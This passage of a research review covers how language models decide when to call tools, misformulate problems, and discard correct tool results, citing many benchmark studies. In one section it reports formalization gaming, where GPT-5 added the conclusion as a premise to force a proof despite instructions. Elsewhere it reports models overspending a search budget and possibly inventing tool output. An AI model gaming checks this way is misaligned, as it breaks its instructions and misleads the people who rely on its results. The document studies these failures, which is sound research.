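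The low rate of needless calls is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' findings, because Soni's prompt told the models when to use a tool and the tasks were of two clearly different kinds. On a school word problem, by contrast, a calculator is always relevant, but whether it is needed depends on the model.

Missed calls are also common in longer tasks. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that connects models to real services, reports that OpenAI's o3 Pro made no call in 40.1 percent of its failed attempts, although the tasks required outside information. In *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), three open models together made 81 errors about whether to call a tool, of which 59 were missed calls and 22 were unnecessary ones. Most of gpt-oss-20b's errors were missed calls (35, against 3 unnecessary ones), while Mistral Small 3.2 made more unnecessary calls (14)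 than it missed (10).

The same model can overuse one tool and underuse another. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B used the calculator too often, but on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it skipped needed searches more often than it made unnecessary ones. Qwen3-4B used the calculator too little and searched too much. Telling either model to call tools more or less often would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other.

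Cheng and colleagues also trained two probes on the models' activations, one to detect whether a question needed a tool and another to predict whether the model would call one. Both were often accurate, though need was harder to detect on TruthfulQA. In the late layers, just before the model began its reply, the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns. Most of the wrong decisions arose between the activations that signaled need and the decision to call a tool. In many cases, the first probe correctly detected whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite.

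The paper calls this a gap between knowing and doing, which may overstate the models' self-knowledge, at least in arithmetic. The test set mixed short sums with long multiplications, so a probe could do well just by detecting long numbers. Even so, the activations contain a useful signal that the models don't act on, which fits the success of Wu and colleagues' need estimator.

### Calling by default on exact calculations

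Because models are poor at judging when they need a calculator, a developer could have them use one for every exact calculation. When the expression is already written out, f and u are close to 1 in a capable model, so a call almost never reduces accuracy. The gain can matter even when unaided accuracy is high. A model that is right 99 percent of the time will make about 100 errors in 10,000 multiplications, and errors like GPT-5.2's on 127 × 82 are hard to pick out from the correct answers.

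Trying to skip unnecessary calls can also lower accuracy by more than the saved effort is worth. On the multiplication problems, Gemma 3 27B got 100 percent right when it always used the calculator and 88 percent when the need estimator determined whether to call it. GPT-OSS-120B got 100 percent and 91 percent under the same two conditions. The calculator ran locally and was free, so skipping calls saved no money.

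Each call interrupts the model and adds latency, which is wasteful for a problem as simple as 7 × 8. For long multiplications, a call is usually faster because it takes a few dozen tokens, while written reasoning can take thousands.

Cost is a stronger objection for paid tools than for calculators. Models are also poor at rationing calls. Wu and colleagues gave them a budget of $10,000 and a price per search, and most overspent even when the prompt stated how many calls they had left. When the prompt left out that number, none kept its calls under control. The surrounding software therefore has to enforce any spending limit.

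Sato argues for avoiding tools where possible, partly because systems without them are simpler to maintain. Sato adds that a model with a calculator may still multiply small numbers itself and get the answer wrong, or skip a call to save space in a long solution. Telling the model in the prompt to use the calculator by default reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the model may not follow the instruction.

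The most serious objection to requiring a tool call for exact calculations is lost accuracy, as in the results on GSM-Hard and on the simple GSM8K problems. But those are word problems, and the rule lets the model reason through the story in text and use the calculator only once it knows what to calculate. The poor results of forced calls on GSM-Hard are therefore weak evidence against the rule.

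The results for Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral on plain multiplication are better evidence against the calculator, because there was no story to misread. For models like these, a calculator can do more harm than good until further training or a better call format fixes this. A developer can check whether the tool helps by testing the model on a few hundred typical calculations with and without it.

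## Calls that pose the wrong problem

A misformulation is a formulation that the tool runs, or tries to run, but that does not express the user's question. Suppose a user asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A model that writes `sum(range(1, 100))` has misformulated the question, because Python's `range` stops before its second number, so the code returns 4,950 instead of 5,050. If the model sent the question to a web search, it would have chosen the wrong tool. If it wrote `sum(range(1, 101)`, it would have left out a bracket, and Python would return an error message.

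Misformulation is the most dangerous of these errors because it is hard to notice. A missing bracket causes an error message, and a page of search results is plainly not a sum, but a call that adds the numbers from 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 100 returns 4,950, which looks as believable as the correct answer, 5,050.

*SemOPT* (2026), a paper on optimisation problems, calls an error syntactic if the program fails to run or the solver finds that no solution exists, and semantic if the program returns a value for the wrong mathematical model. The two categories can overlap, because a misread condition can also leave a problem without a solution, which makes some misformulations visible.

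Errors caused by choosing the wrong tool can also look like misreadings of the problem. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, tested models on rules with exceptions, such as that birds fly unless they are penguins. These rules treat a statement as false until there is evidence for it, which an SMT solver such as Z3 has no direct way to express. On one set of such problems, five models averaged 35.8 percent with an SMT solver, barely better than guessing, and 92.9 percent with a solver designed for such rules. The models could evidently interpret the rules, so most of the errors came from the choice of solver.

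### Kinds of misformulation

The table gives an invented example of each common kind. None of these calls would produce an error message.

| Error | Question | Formulation | Result | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed conditional | Every manager is an employee, and Bo is an employee. Is Bo a manager? | `Employee(x) → Manager(x)` | Yes | Undetermined |
| Wrong quantifier | Four of five doors are locked. Are all of them locked? | `any(locked)` | True | False |
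| Dropped condition | How many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 but not by 5? | Counts all multiples of 3 | 33 | 27 |
| Invented condition | How many two-digit numbers have digits that add up to 8? | Also requires two different digits | 7 | 8 |
| Wrong period | What does $1,000 grow to in a year at 1 percent a month? | `1000 * 1.01` | 1,010 | 1,126.83 |
| Off-by-one range | How many days does a festival from 3 to 9 June last? | `9 - 3` | 6 | 7 |
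| Premature rounding | If 700 screws cost $10, what do 600 cost? | `round(10/700, 2) * 600` | 6.00 | 8.57 |
| Wrong entity | How many people live in Paris, Texas? | Looks up Paris, France | About 2.1 million | About 24,000 |

Models can also make mistakes when translating a problem into logical formulas. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists 13 kinds of error, including "and" in place of "if … then", a missing "not", and a conclusion added as a premise. The list draws partly on a study of 604,000 wrong translations by students, so people make many of the same mistakes.

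Swapped arguments are especially hard to repair. In *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026), models wrote queries to find passages in large programs. A query meant to test whether one text contains another might name the two in the wrong order. Because both are text, the query passes syntax and type checks but often returns nothing. The models struggled to correct such queries even after several rounds of feedback.

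### Reversing a rule in the Dana example

The Dana example had three premises: every manager is an employee, no employee is paid hourly, and Dana is a manager. Together they contradict the claim that Dana is paid hourly. Suppose the model reverses the first rule and writes that every employee is a manager:

```
(assert (forall ((x Person)) (=> (Employee x) (Manager x))))
```

All the other lines stay the same. When the model adds the claim, the solver now returns "sat", because every line holds if Dana is a manager but not an employee and is paid hourly. When the model adds the negation of the claim instead, the solver again returns "sat", since Dana might not be paid hourly, so the verdict changes from "no" to "undetermined".

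The solver has made no mistake. The reversed premises don't make Dana an employee, so the rule about hourly pay need not apply. The check for contradictory premises doesn't catch the reversal, because the reversed premises are consistent. The answer "undetermined" also raises no suspicion, because it is often correct in such problems.

Other questions would not expose the error. Neither version of the rule determines whether Dana is paid monthly, so the reversed formula would pass a test based on that question.

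### How often formulations run, and how often they are right

Two measures separate code that fails from code that answers the wrong question. The execution rate is the share of questions for which the system produces a formulation that runs. Accuracy among executable formulations is the share of those questions that it answers correctly. If the system gives no answer when nothing runs, then

overall accuracy = execution rate × accuracy among executable formulations

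Recent models still lose accuracy on both counts. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had three models write programs for 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling and route planning, and ran the programs on 4,577 instances. The models wrote either their own search in Python or a list of constraints for the OR-Tools solver, in Python or in MiniZinc, a language for writing constraints. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of instances for which the program returned an answer in the required format within 256 seconds. The second is the percentage of those answers that were right.

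| Model | Own search in Python | OR-Tools, through Python | OR-Tools, through MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.1 / 81.2 | 78.6 / 89.3 | 56.5 / 92.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.8 / 85.6 | 81.6 / 87.8 | 58.8 / 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.8 / 60.9 | 52.3 / 83.9 | 33.8 / 88.8 |

The models returned the fewest answers with MiniZinc, but those answers were the most reliable. MiniZinc rejects badly formed constraints before the solver starts, and the models seem to write it less well. Every model solved the most instances with OR-Tools through Python, but more than one in ten of the answers returned that way were wrong.

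Both measures depend on what counts as running. When Ni and colleagues had GPT-4o write one program for each law school question, 97.4 percent of the programs ran, and 46.9 percent of those gave the right answer. In their main results, a program counted as executable only if it also singled out exactly one answer option. Under this stricter definition, the execution rate was 44.6 percent and accuracy among executable programs was 89.4 percent. Accuracy was higher mainly because most of the misformulated programs now counted as non-executable, not because the programs were much better.

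### Misreading the text and mistranslating it

A formulation can be wrong because the model misunderstood the text or because it understood the text but translated it badly. For *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had two experts examine 100 mathematical statements that models had written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. The experts identified six common types of error, which the researchers sort into these two groups. A model misunderstands the text if it gets the meaning wrong, or omits or adds a concept or condition. It mistranslates the text if it chooses the wrong Lean object, gets the logical structure wrong or leaves out a type that Lean needs.

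In one problem, doughnuts cost $7.49 a dozen, and the task is to find the lowest price for at least 550 of them. The answer is $344.54, for 46 dozen. Kimina-Autoformalizer, a specialised translation model, wrote the price as n × 7.49, where n is a multiple of 12 and at least 550. This formula prices each doughnut at $7.49, so the lowest total is $4,134.48. The model's statement also contained a type error, but fixing that would have left the price wrong. Claude 4 interpreted the problem correctly but used a Lean function that doesn't exist, a mistake that an error message could help fix.

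The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since knowing Lean better won't help a model that doesn't know what a dozen means. But experts have to infer the cause from the finished statement, and that isn't always possible. For example, the reversed rule about managers could come from misreading the sentence or from a slip in writing the formula.

### Where misformulations come from

Wang and colleagues audited the code behind 750 wrong answers from the programs that used OR-Tools through Python. In every case, the error was in the formulation rather than the solver. They attribute 38 percent of the errors to dropped conditions, 36 percent to confusion about the answer format, 16 percent to a familiar but unsuitable template and 10 percent to misread special values in the data.

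These shares are rough, because the 750 answers come from only 12 problems and nearly every problem was assigned a single cause. Some failures are also hard to blame on the models. In a problem about kidney exchanges, the task description was unclear about how to mark an unmatched pair. All three models linked the pair to itself, which the checking program rejected.

Dropped conditions appear to be common elsewhere too. In *FrontierOR* (2026), 39.1 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were in specifying constraints, more than any other kind. For the newer Claude Fable 5, ordinary programming errors were the largest group, at 32.0 percent.

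Models seem to drop more constraints when they have more to read. Ishay and Lee gave models puzzles with and without a guide to the solver's language. The reasoning models left out 46 constraints in total without a guide, 66 with a guide of 22,000 tokens, and only 32 with a shortened version of 2,600 tokens. The guides contained no information about the puzzles, so the difference probably comes from how well the models kept track of the constraints.

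Another cause is a premise missing from the text, such as that a shop's sales exclude cancelled orders. Data can also contain unstated conventions. In one of Wang and colleagues' problems, a fuel cost of 0 meant that a move was free, but GPT-5.3-Codex took it to mean that there was no road, so its program ruled out every free move. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models also fill such gaps in legal texts with their own assumptions.

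When a problem resembles a more familiar one, models can add conditions from the familiar problem that the text doesn't contain. In the travelling purchaser problem, a buyer collects a list of goods as cheaply as possible and may skip cities, whereas the route in the better-known travelling salesman problem has to include every city. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required the buyer to visit every city. Two separately developed models are unlikely to add the same condition by chance, which supports the explanation that they took it from the salesman problem. A stronger test would be to present the problem under an unfamiliar name and check whether the extra condition disappears.

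A model may also start writing code before it has worked out what to calculate. Ni and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 write a plan before each program. Planning raised accuracy from 94.9 to 99.6 percent on ProntoQA and from 36.4 to 41.8 percent on the law school questions, most of which GPT-4 still got wrong. It made no real difference on a set of puzzles about ordering objects, where accuracy was already above 98 percent.

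### Bending a formulation to get a result

Pressure to produce a working proof may also lead models to distort the problem. Kim and colleagues call this formalization gaming, and define it as an unfaithful translation that makes a proof succeed where a faithful one would not. The definition covers only the outcome, not intent.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove them, with up to three attempts at code that compiles. In one condition, the models chose the answer themselves. In another, they had to prove a specified answer or report failure. Each problem was run twice in that condition, once with "true" as the specified answer and once with "false". A third condition added a hint that "a straightforward literal translation" might not be enough, and removed the example in which a model reported failure.

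The models mostly gave up rather than force a proof. When the researchers specified the answer, the models reported failure in 40 to 76 percent of cases, which is the correct response if the specified answer is wrong. On 7 to 11 of the 203 FOLIO problems, a model proved both answers. Most of these problems were faulty, usually because their premises contradicted each other. Excluding the faulty problems reduced the number to between 0 and 4.

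Kim and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic gaming, but the hint may have had some effect. Claude Opus 4.5 checked the wrong answers that came with a valid proof and judged the translation unfaithful in 17 of 49 cases with the hint and 12 of 75 without it. These numbers are small, and the judge makes mistakes. In one problem, it missed that DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

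The results changed when the researchers separated translation from proof, so that the model first wrote the premises and conclusion in Lean and then had to prove the conclusion without changing either. GPT-5 added a premise in 107 of 909 runs, although the instructions forbade it. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. On problems where GPT-5 added a premise in only some runs, those runs took 2.06 attempts on average and the others took 1.31, so GPT-5 seems to add premises after failed proofs. This is the best evidence that pressure to finish can lead a model to misstate the problem.

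DeepSeek-R1 added a premise only once, but it made mistakes earlier, in the translation. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most in the last summer Olympics. A proof also needs the premise that the Tokyo Games were the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the sentence faithfully, couldn't prove the conclusion and added the conclusion as a premise, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the sentence about Tokyo as if it already referred to the last summer Olympics, so the translated premise was the same as the conclusion. Comparing the two stages reveals GPT-5's addition but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation.

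### Returning error messages

The simplest remedy is to return the tool's output to the model and let it revise the program. In Ishay and Lee's experiments, this raised average accuracy from 54.6 to 78.0 percent. The table gives the number of faults in the final programs that four reasoning models wrote for three sets of puzzles.

| Fault | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not run | 360 | 18 |
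| It runs out of time | 17 | 9 |
| It has no solution | 116 | 104 |
| It returns a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

Nearly all the improvement came from fixing programs that had failed to run. The number of programs that returned a wrong solution rose slightly, probably because some of the repaired programs also contained a misreading of the problem that a syntax error had hidden. The models could reject a solution that looked wrong, but 5.1 percent of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro approved were incorrect, as were 37.3 percent of those that DeepSeek V3 approved.

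Wang and colleagues found the same limit when they allowed up to four rounds of revision, which mostly fixed crashes, timeouts and badly formatted answers. If a language model leaves out a condition, OR-Tools solves the remaining problem and reports that the solution is optimal, so there is no error to send back to it.

Ni and colleagues suggest that further repairs don't necessarily make programs more faithful. In their test with GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 36.1 percent without repairs to 45.7 percent with up to two rounds of repair, then fell to 36.5 percent with up to three. Most of that drop must come from chance differences between the runs, because only 6 of the 230 programs still failed to run after two rounds. A third round could therefore have changed at most 6 answers, while the drop amounts to 21 answers.

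### Translating the formula back into prose

A user who can't read formulas can still check one by reading a translation of it into prose. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) automates part of this check. A model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into prose, and the prose into a second formula. Z3 then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model identifies which of the three translations failed and redoes it.

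The researchers applied this to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A separate language model judged how much the meaning changed between the original text and the reconstructed prose. After repairs, the change was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for rules that still failed the test as for those that passed, so the test is informative. GPT-5.2 was unreliable at finding the faulty step, but the repairs worked well again when Claude took over only that task.

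This test would miss the reversed rule in the Dana example. The formula translates to "every employee is a manager", which translates back to the same formula, so the rule passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that both formulas can have the same wrong meaning. A bad translation back into prose can also make a correct formula fail.

Somebody therefore has to compare the new sentence with the original, and a model can get that comparison wrong too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) studied a translator called Herald on a set of competition problems. An automated judge compared each problem with the prose version of its translation and accepted a translation for 97.5 percent of the problems, while human experts accepted one for only 62.7 percent.

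When Herald had one attempt at each problem, the judge accepted 49.6 percent of the translations and the experts accepted 55.3 percent, so the judge was not simply lenient. The large gap appeared when Herald had 128 attempts. More attempts give the judge more chances to accept a wrong translation, so the procedure probably selects errors that the judge fails to detect.

### Comparing several formulations

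If a model misreads a question partly by chance, several independent attempts should not all contain the same misreading. Draft-and-Prune (March 2026), Ni and colleagues' method for the law school questions, relies on this. The model writes programs from several plans, each of which lists the people and objects involved, the values they can take, and the constraint that each sentence becomes. It gets up to two chances to repair each program. A filter keeps the programs that allow exactly one answer option, and a vote among the remaining programs decides the answer.

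With one program per question, GPT-4's program passed the filter for 43.3 percent of questions, and 84.1 percent of those answers were right. With 20 programs per question, at least one passed for 91.7 percent of questions, and 85.5 percent of those answers were right. The extra attempts mainly raised the chance that a program would pass, and hardly changed how reliable the resulting answers were.

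This works only if the attempts differ. When GPT-4o drafted its plans with as little randomness as possible, 39.4 percent of the individual programs were right, and the method answered 60.2 percent of the questions correctly. With the normal amount of randomness, about as many programs were right (39.1 percent), but the method answered 78.0 percent of the questions correctly. The newer models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.9 and 95.7 percent, close to the highest score possible with the faulty answer key.

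The filter can't catch a program that misstates the problem but still allows exactly one option. In a closer look at GPT-4o's results, 50 questions remained wrong. For 24 of them, the filter had rejected all 20 programs. For 13, every program that passed the filter was wrong, and for the other 13, a correct program passed but lost the vote.

Comparison also fails when every attempt contains the same mistake. Brunello and colleagues report that different families of models tend to make different errors in translation, which is a reason to use several models. But in Wang and colleagues' audit, all three models failed on the same four problems. On one, about placing coins on a grid, each model got 25 instances wrong by leaving out a condition, so a vote among the three would have confirmed the error.

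### Testing on small known cases

A program that should work for any numbers can be tested on numbers small enough to check by hand. With 3 in place of 100, the faulty sum at the start of this section returns 3 (1 + 2) instead of 6 (1 + 2 + 3). Formulas can also be tested on a case with a known answer. If every manager is an employee, there can't be a manager who isn't an employee. If the rule is reversed to say that every employee is a manager, the solver returns "sat" when it checks whether such a manager could exist, which exposes the mistake.

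A test's expected result has to come from outside the formulation. If the model works it out from the same misreading of the problem, the test passes even though the formulation is wrong. Checking that a program runs on a small case isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues' system ran each program on a small instance first, but checked only whether the program finished and returned an answer in a valid format.

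A correct result on a small case proves little if the error doesn't affect that case. For example, if the buyer in the travelling purchaser problem needs something from every city, the unwanted condition has no effect. Similarly, programs that produced wrong reference answers in GSM-Hard had given the right answers to the original word problems.

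## Correct results that models discard

A model can formulate a question well, get a correct return from a tool and still give a different answer, which this report calls an override. A return is correct only if it is the value the question needs. If a calculator returns 62 for the bakery problem and the model rejects it and answers 74, that isn't an override, because 62 is not the right answer. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, use "override" for the reverse case, in which a wrong return replaces an answer the model gets right without the tool.

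### When disagreeing with a tool is reasonable

A model usually can't tell whether a return is correct. It can only notice that the return differs from the result of its own reasoning. Suppose its calls produce the right value 95 percent of the time, its unaided reasoning is right 80 percent of the time, and the two go wrong independently. Out of 100 questions, we would expect:

| | Own reasoning right | Own reasoning wrong |
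|---|---|---|
| Return right | 76 | 19 |
| Return wrong | 4 | 1 |

Assuming that two wrong results rarely coincide, the tool's result and the model's own result agree on 76 questions and disagree on the other 24. When they disagree, the tool's result is right 19 times (79 percent), the model's is right 4 times, and both are wrong once.

A model that always accepted the tool's result would answer 95 questions correctly. If it followed its own reasoning in a random half of the cases where the two disagreed, it would answer 87 or 88 correctly. A model that chose correctly in every disagreement would answer 99 correctly, so rejecting a result can improve accuracy, but only if the model has a good way to identify wrong results.

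The 95 percent covers both formulation and execution. An interpreter hardly ever miscalculates, so most of the doubt concerns the formulation. Suppose a confusing problem lowers the chance of a right formulation to 70 percent, while the model's unaided reasoning stays at 80. The results now disagree on 44 questions out of 100. The return is right in 14 of those cases (32 percent) and the model's own result in 24 (55 percent), so the model should now favour its own reasoning. In general, if c is the chance that a call gives the right value and a is the accuracy of the unaided answer, the return is the better bet when

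c × (1 − a) > a × (1 − c)

which simplifies to c > a.

In practice, the errors are not independent. A model that misreads a problem often gets the same wrong result from its program and its written reasoning, so the two don't disagree. If this explains four of the five wrong calls in the first example, the results disagree on only 17 questions, and the program's result is right in 16 of them, or 94 percent. When the model reads the problem the same way both times, a disagreement usually means a slip in the written calculation.

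A failed check is a good reason to reject a tool's result. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of corrupted tool output, describes a tool that returned 156/5 for the integral of 4x² from 1 to 3. In one run, the model worked out the integral itself. The antiderivative, 4x³/3, is 36 at x = 3 and 4/3 at x = 1, so the integral is 104/3. The model rejected the tool's result and answered correctly.

### An audit of wrong answers

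Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, looked for cases in which open models that had learned to run Python through reinforcement learning overrode a program's output. They used a language model to judge more than 32,000 solutions. Between 40 and 60 percent of the wrong answers contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and a program's output, and in over half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. Cases in which the model ignored a correct output made up at least 15 percent of the errors for each of four models on each of four datasets.

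One of their examples asks for the smallest squared distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The squared distance to a point on the curve is x² + (x²/2 − 9)². Writing u for x² turns this into

u²/4 − 8u + 81

which is smallest at u = 16, where it equals 64 − 128 + 81 = 17. The model's program returned 17, but the model had arrived at 18 in its reasoning and gave that as its answer. The number 18 is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the x-axis, though the model may have reached it in another way.

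The model could have settled this conflict without redoing the derivation if its program had also printed the nearest point. At x = 4, the curve has y = −1, so the squared distance is 16 + 1 = 17, which is less than 18 and proves that 18 is wrong.

The percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often a model is right when it rejects a tool's result. A model that always chose its own answer over a conflicting tool result, and was usually right, would still sometimes discard a correct result and answer wrongly.

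The count of ignored returns can also include solutions where the model miscopied the program's result, or where it ran a second program and used a wrong result from that one. This is because the judge is told to check only whether the program's result was correct in a solution that ended in a wrong answer, not why the model answered something else. All the counted solutions are overrides by the definition above, but only some come from a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool.

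### Scoring the program before trusting its result

The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose requires no further training. Their software pauses the model after each program and calculates a confidence score:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the program and pᵢ is the highest probability the model gave to any token at position i. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities, so a few very uncertain tokens lower it more than they would lower an ordinary average.

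If the score is at least 0.96, the software adds a first-person sentence to the model's text stating "great confidence in the code above" and that the model should believe the result. If the score is lower, the added sentence states that the model has no confidence in the code and should consider improving it or changing its reasoning. In a hypothetical program of 100 tokens, if 96 have a probability of 0.99 and four have 0.5, the score is 0.963 and the software adds the first message. If a fifth token has a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.99, the score drops to 0.957 and the software adds the second message.

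The method rightly directs doubt at the formulation, since that is what the score concerns. But a model can write a wrong formulation with high confidence. The faulty sum `sum(range(1, 100))` is ordinary Python, so its tokens may all be probable. The formula also uses the highest probability at each position, even if the software picked a less likely token, so it measures how certain the model was about what to write, which can differ from the probability of what it wrote.

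The table gives average accuracy (in percent) on five mathematics benchmarks. It also splits the gain (in percentage points) between Minerva (a set of university science problems) and the other four benchmarks.

| Model | Average accuracy | Gain on Minerva | Mean gain on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL-7B | 54.8 → 60.0 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Effective TIR-7B | 55.5 → 61.2 | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| VerlTool-7B | 54.2 → 58.3 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
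| SimpleTIR-7B | 56.3 → 61.3 | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| ReTool-32B | 61.7 → 69.2 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| SimpleTIR-32B | 60.6 → 64.7 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| ReTool-4B | 32.0 → 37.4 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| DemyAgent-4B | 51.1 → 55.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

The average gains range from 4.1 to 7.5 points. For VerlTool-7B and SimpleTIR-7B, more than 60 percent of the total gain comes from Minerva, and the paper doesn't explain why that set benefits so much. Minerva accounts for less of the larger models' gains. ReTool-32B gained most on two school competitions, but its gains of 13.4 points on AIME 2024 and 12.5 points on AMC 2023 amount to only four and five problems.

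The best evidence that the score is informative comes from varying the threshold. With a very low threshold, the model is always told to trust its programs, and with a very high one, it is always told to think again. Accuracy fell in both cases but stayed high for thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98, so neither instruction alone can explain the gains. On AIME 2025, three of the 7-billion-parameter models gained 4.4 to 6.7 points, or one to two problems out of 30. The method made overrides less common, but some still occurred because the models didn't always follow the added sentence.

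### Tool answers without a tool

The workshop paper *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) compared answers from memory with answers from tools on benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the two answers conflicted, and breaks those conflicts down by which answer was right.

| Model | Conflicts | Only tool answer right | Only memory answer right | Both wrong |
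|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| Groq Llama 3 8B | 83.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 44.0 |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 24.9 |

The paper states an average conflict rate of 49.8 percent, but the mean of these seven rates is 39.9 percent.

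A more serious problem with the tool answers is that the models may have made up the tools' output. The researchers told the models to answer using only external tools and to document how they used them, but the paper names no calculator, interpreter or search engine that the models could call, and describes no software that ran their requests.

The results fit that suspicion. QwQ's tool answers were correct on 26.7 percent of all questions and its answers from memory on 54.5 percent, with both figures including the questions where both answers were right. A working tool could lower accuracy this much if the model used it very badly, but an invented tool would be a simpler explanation.

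The researchers then showed each model both of its answers and asked it to resolve the conflict. GPT-4o ended up wrong 41.9 percent of the time when only the tool answer was right and 41.7 percent of the time when only the memory answer was right, so it showed almost no preference for either source. The first figure would measure how often GPT-4o overrides correct tool results if a tool had produced the tool answers. Without evidence that one did, the study mainly shows that models give different answers to differently worded prompts and are poor at choosing between them.

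### Miscopied results

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (October 2026) ran an experiment with a real tool and could trace where each correct result was lost. They gave models PHREEQC, a water chemistry simulator, and 158 multiple-choice questions, most with options that differ only in the last digit. The simulator writes a long report. On request, it also writes chosen values with more digits to a second file. In one condition, the software pasted the report into the model's input. In another, the model received a table of contents and had to choose which parts to open.

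PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could re-run all 11,007 calls. For each attempt at a numerical question, they checked whether the model's simulation had produced the correct value, whether the model had seen that value and whether it had given it as its answer. GPT-5.2 computed the correct value about as often with the pasted report (65.0 percent) as with the table of contents (62.5 percent). But once it had seen the value, it answered correctly 95.3 percent of the time with the pasted report and 82.4 percent with the table of contents.

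With the table of contents, GPT-5.2 never opened the report in 60 percent of its attempts and usually read the file with the extra digits. In an example from GPT-5.1, that file gave a pH of 2.75065, and the options included 2.750 and 2.751. The model cut off the last digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750. The unopened report gave 2.751. When cutting off digits would lead to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose it in 26 of 35 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1 of 35.

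In these overrides, the model accepted the tool's result but miscopied it, so an instruction to trust the tool would not obviously help.

An instruction to round correctly didn't help either. GPT-5.2 still chose the cut-off value in 17 of 25 cases. Telling the models to take the value from the report did help. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 then answered correctly about 99 percent of the time when they had seen the right value. Pasting in the reports that were short enough had a similar effect.

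To rule out differences between simulations, the researchers also stopped 131 of GPT-5.2's attempts after their first successful run and continued each one under both conditions. Accuracy was 71.2 percent with the pasted report and 61.8 percent with the table of contents.

The experiment shows that the way a tool's result reaches the model can cause the model to override it, but the size of this effect depends on the questions. Few people would mind whether a pH is 2.750 or 2.751, so in most settings a model that cut off these digits would still get full credit.

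### Commitment to an earlier answer

In the distance problem, the program returned the whole number 17 and the model answered 18, which a miscopied digit can't explain. A model may be less likely to change an answer it has already written down. Having an answer before seeing the tool's result is probably common, because some models call a tool only after they have reached a conclusion. *Beyond Accuracy: Unveiling Inefficiency Patterns in Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B-Thinking using Python to check its own reasoning rather than to solve the problem.

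Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of seeing an earlier answer in a study of overconfidence and changes of mind in language models. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and then answered again. It could see its first answer in half of the conditions, while the researchers replaced that answer with "xx" in the rest.

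When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched in 85.0 percent of cases if that answer was hidden but only 39.2 percent if it was visible. The questions and the advice were the same, so the difference comes from seeing the answer. In a second task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted wrong answers 74.5 percent of the time and its own answers 8.8 percent of the time, so a simple habit of copying the visible answer doesn't explain the effect.

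The same experiment complicates the picture of a stubborn model. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's confidence with that of an ideal reasoner who combines the first answer and the advice by Bayes' rule. If a model is 80 percent sure of one of two options and advice with 95 percent accuracy favours the other, its confidence in the first option should fall to

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17 percent

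When its first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence by an average of about 2.6 times as much as this rule requires. So models can overreact to contradiction and still keep their first answer too often when they can see it. The advice was presented as coming from another model, and a program's output might influence models more.

Other studies suggest that models treat their own text differently from text supplied by others. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models failed to correct errors in their own output in an average of 64.5 percent of cases, though they could correct the same errors in a user's text. Appending the word "Wait" reduced this rate by 89.3 percent, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), so the models could find many of the errors when prompted to look. Pointing out an error may not be enough, however.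 *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that mistakes in earlier text continued to distort a model's reasoning even after an explicit signal that they were mistakes.

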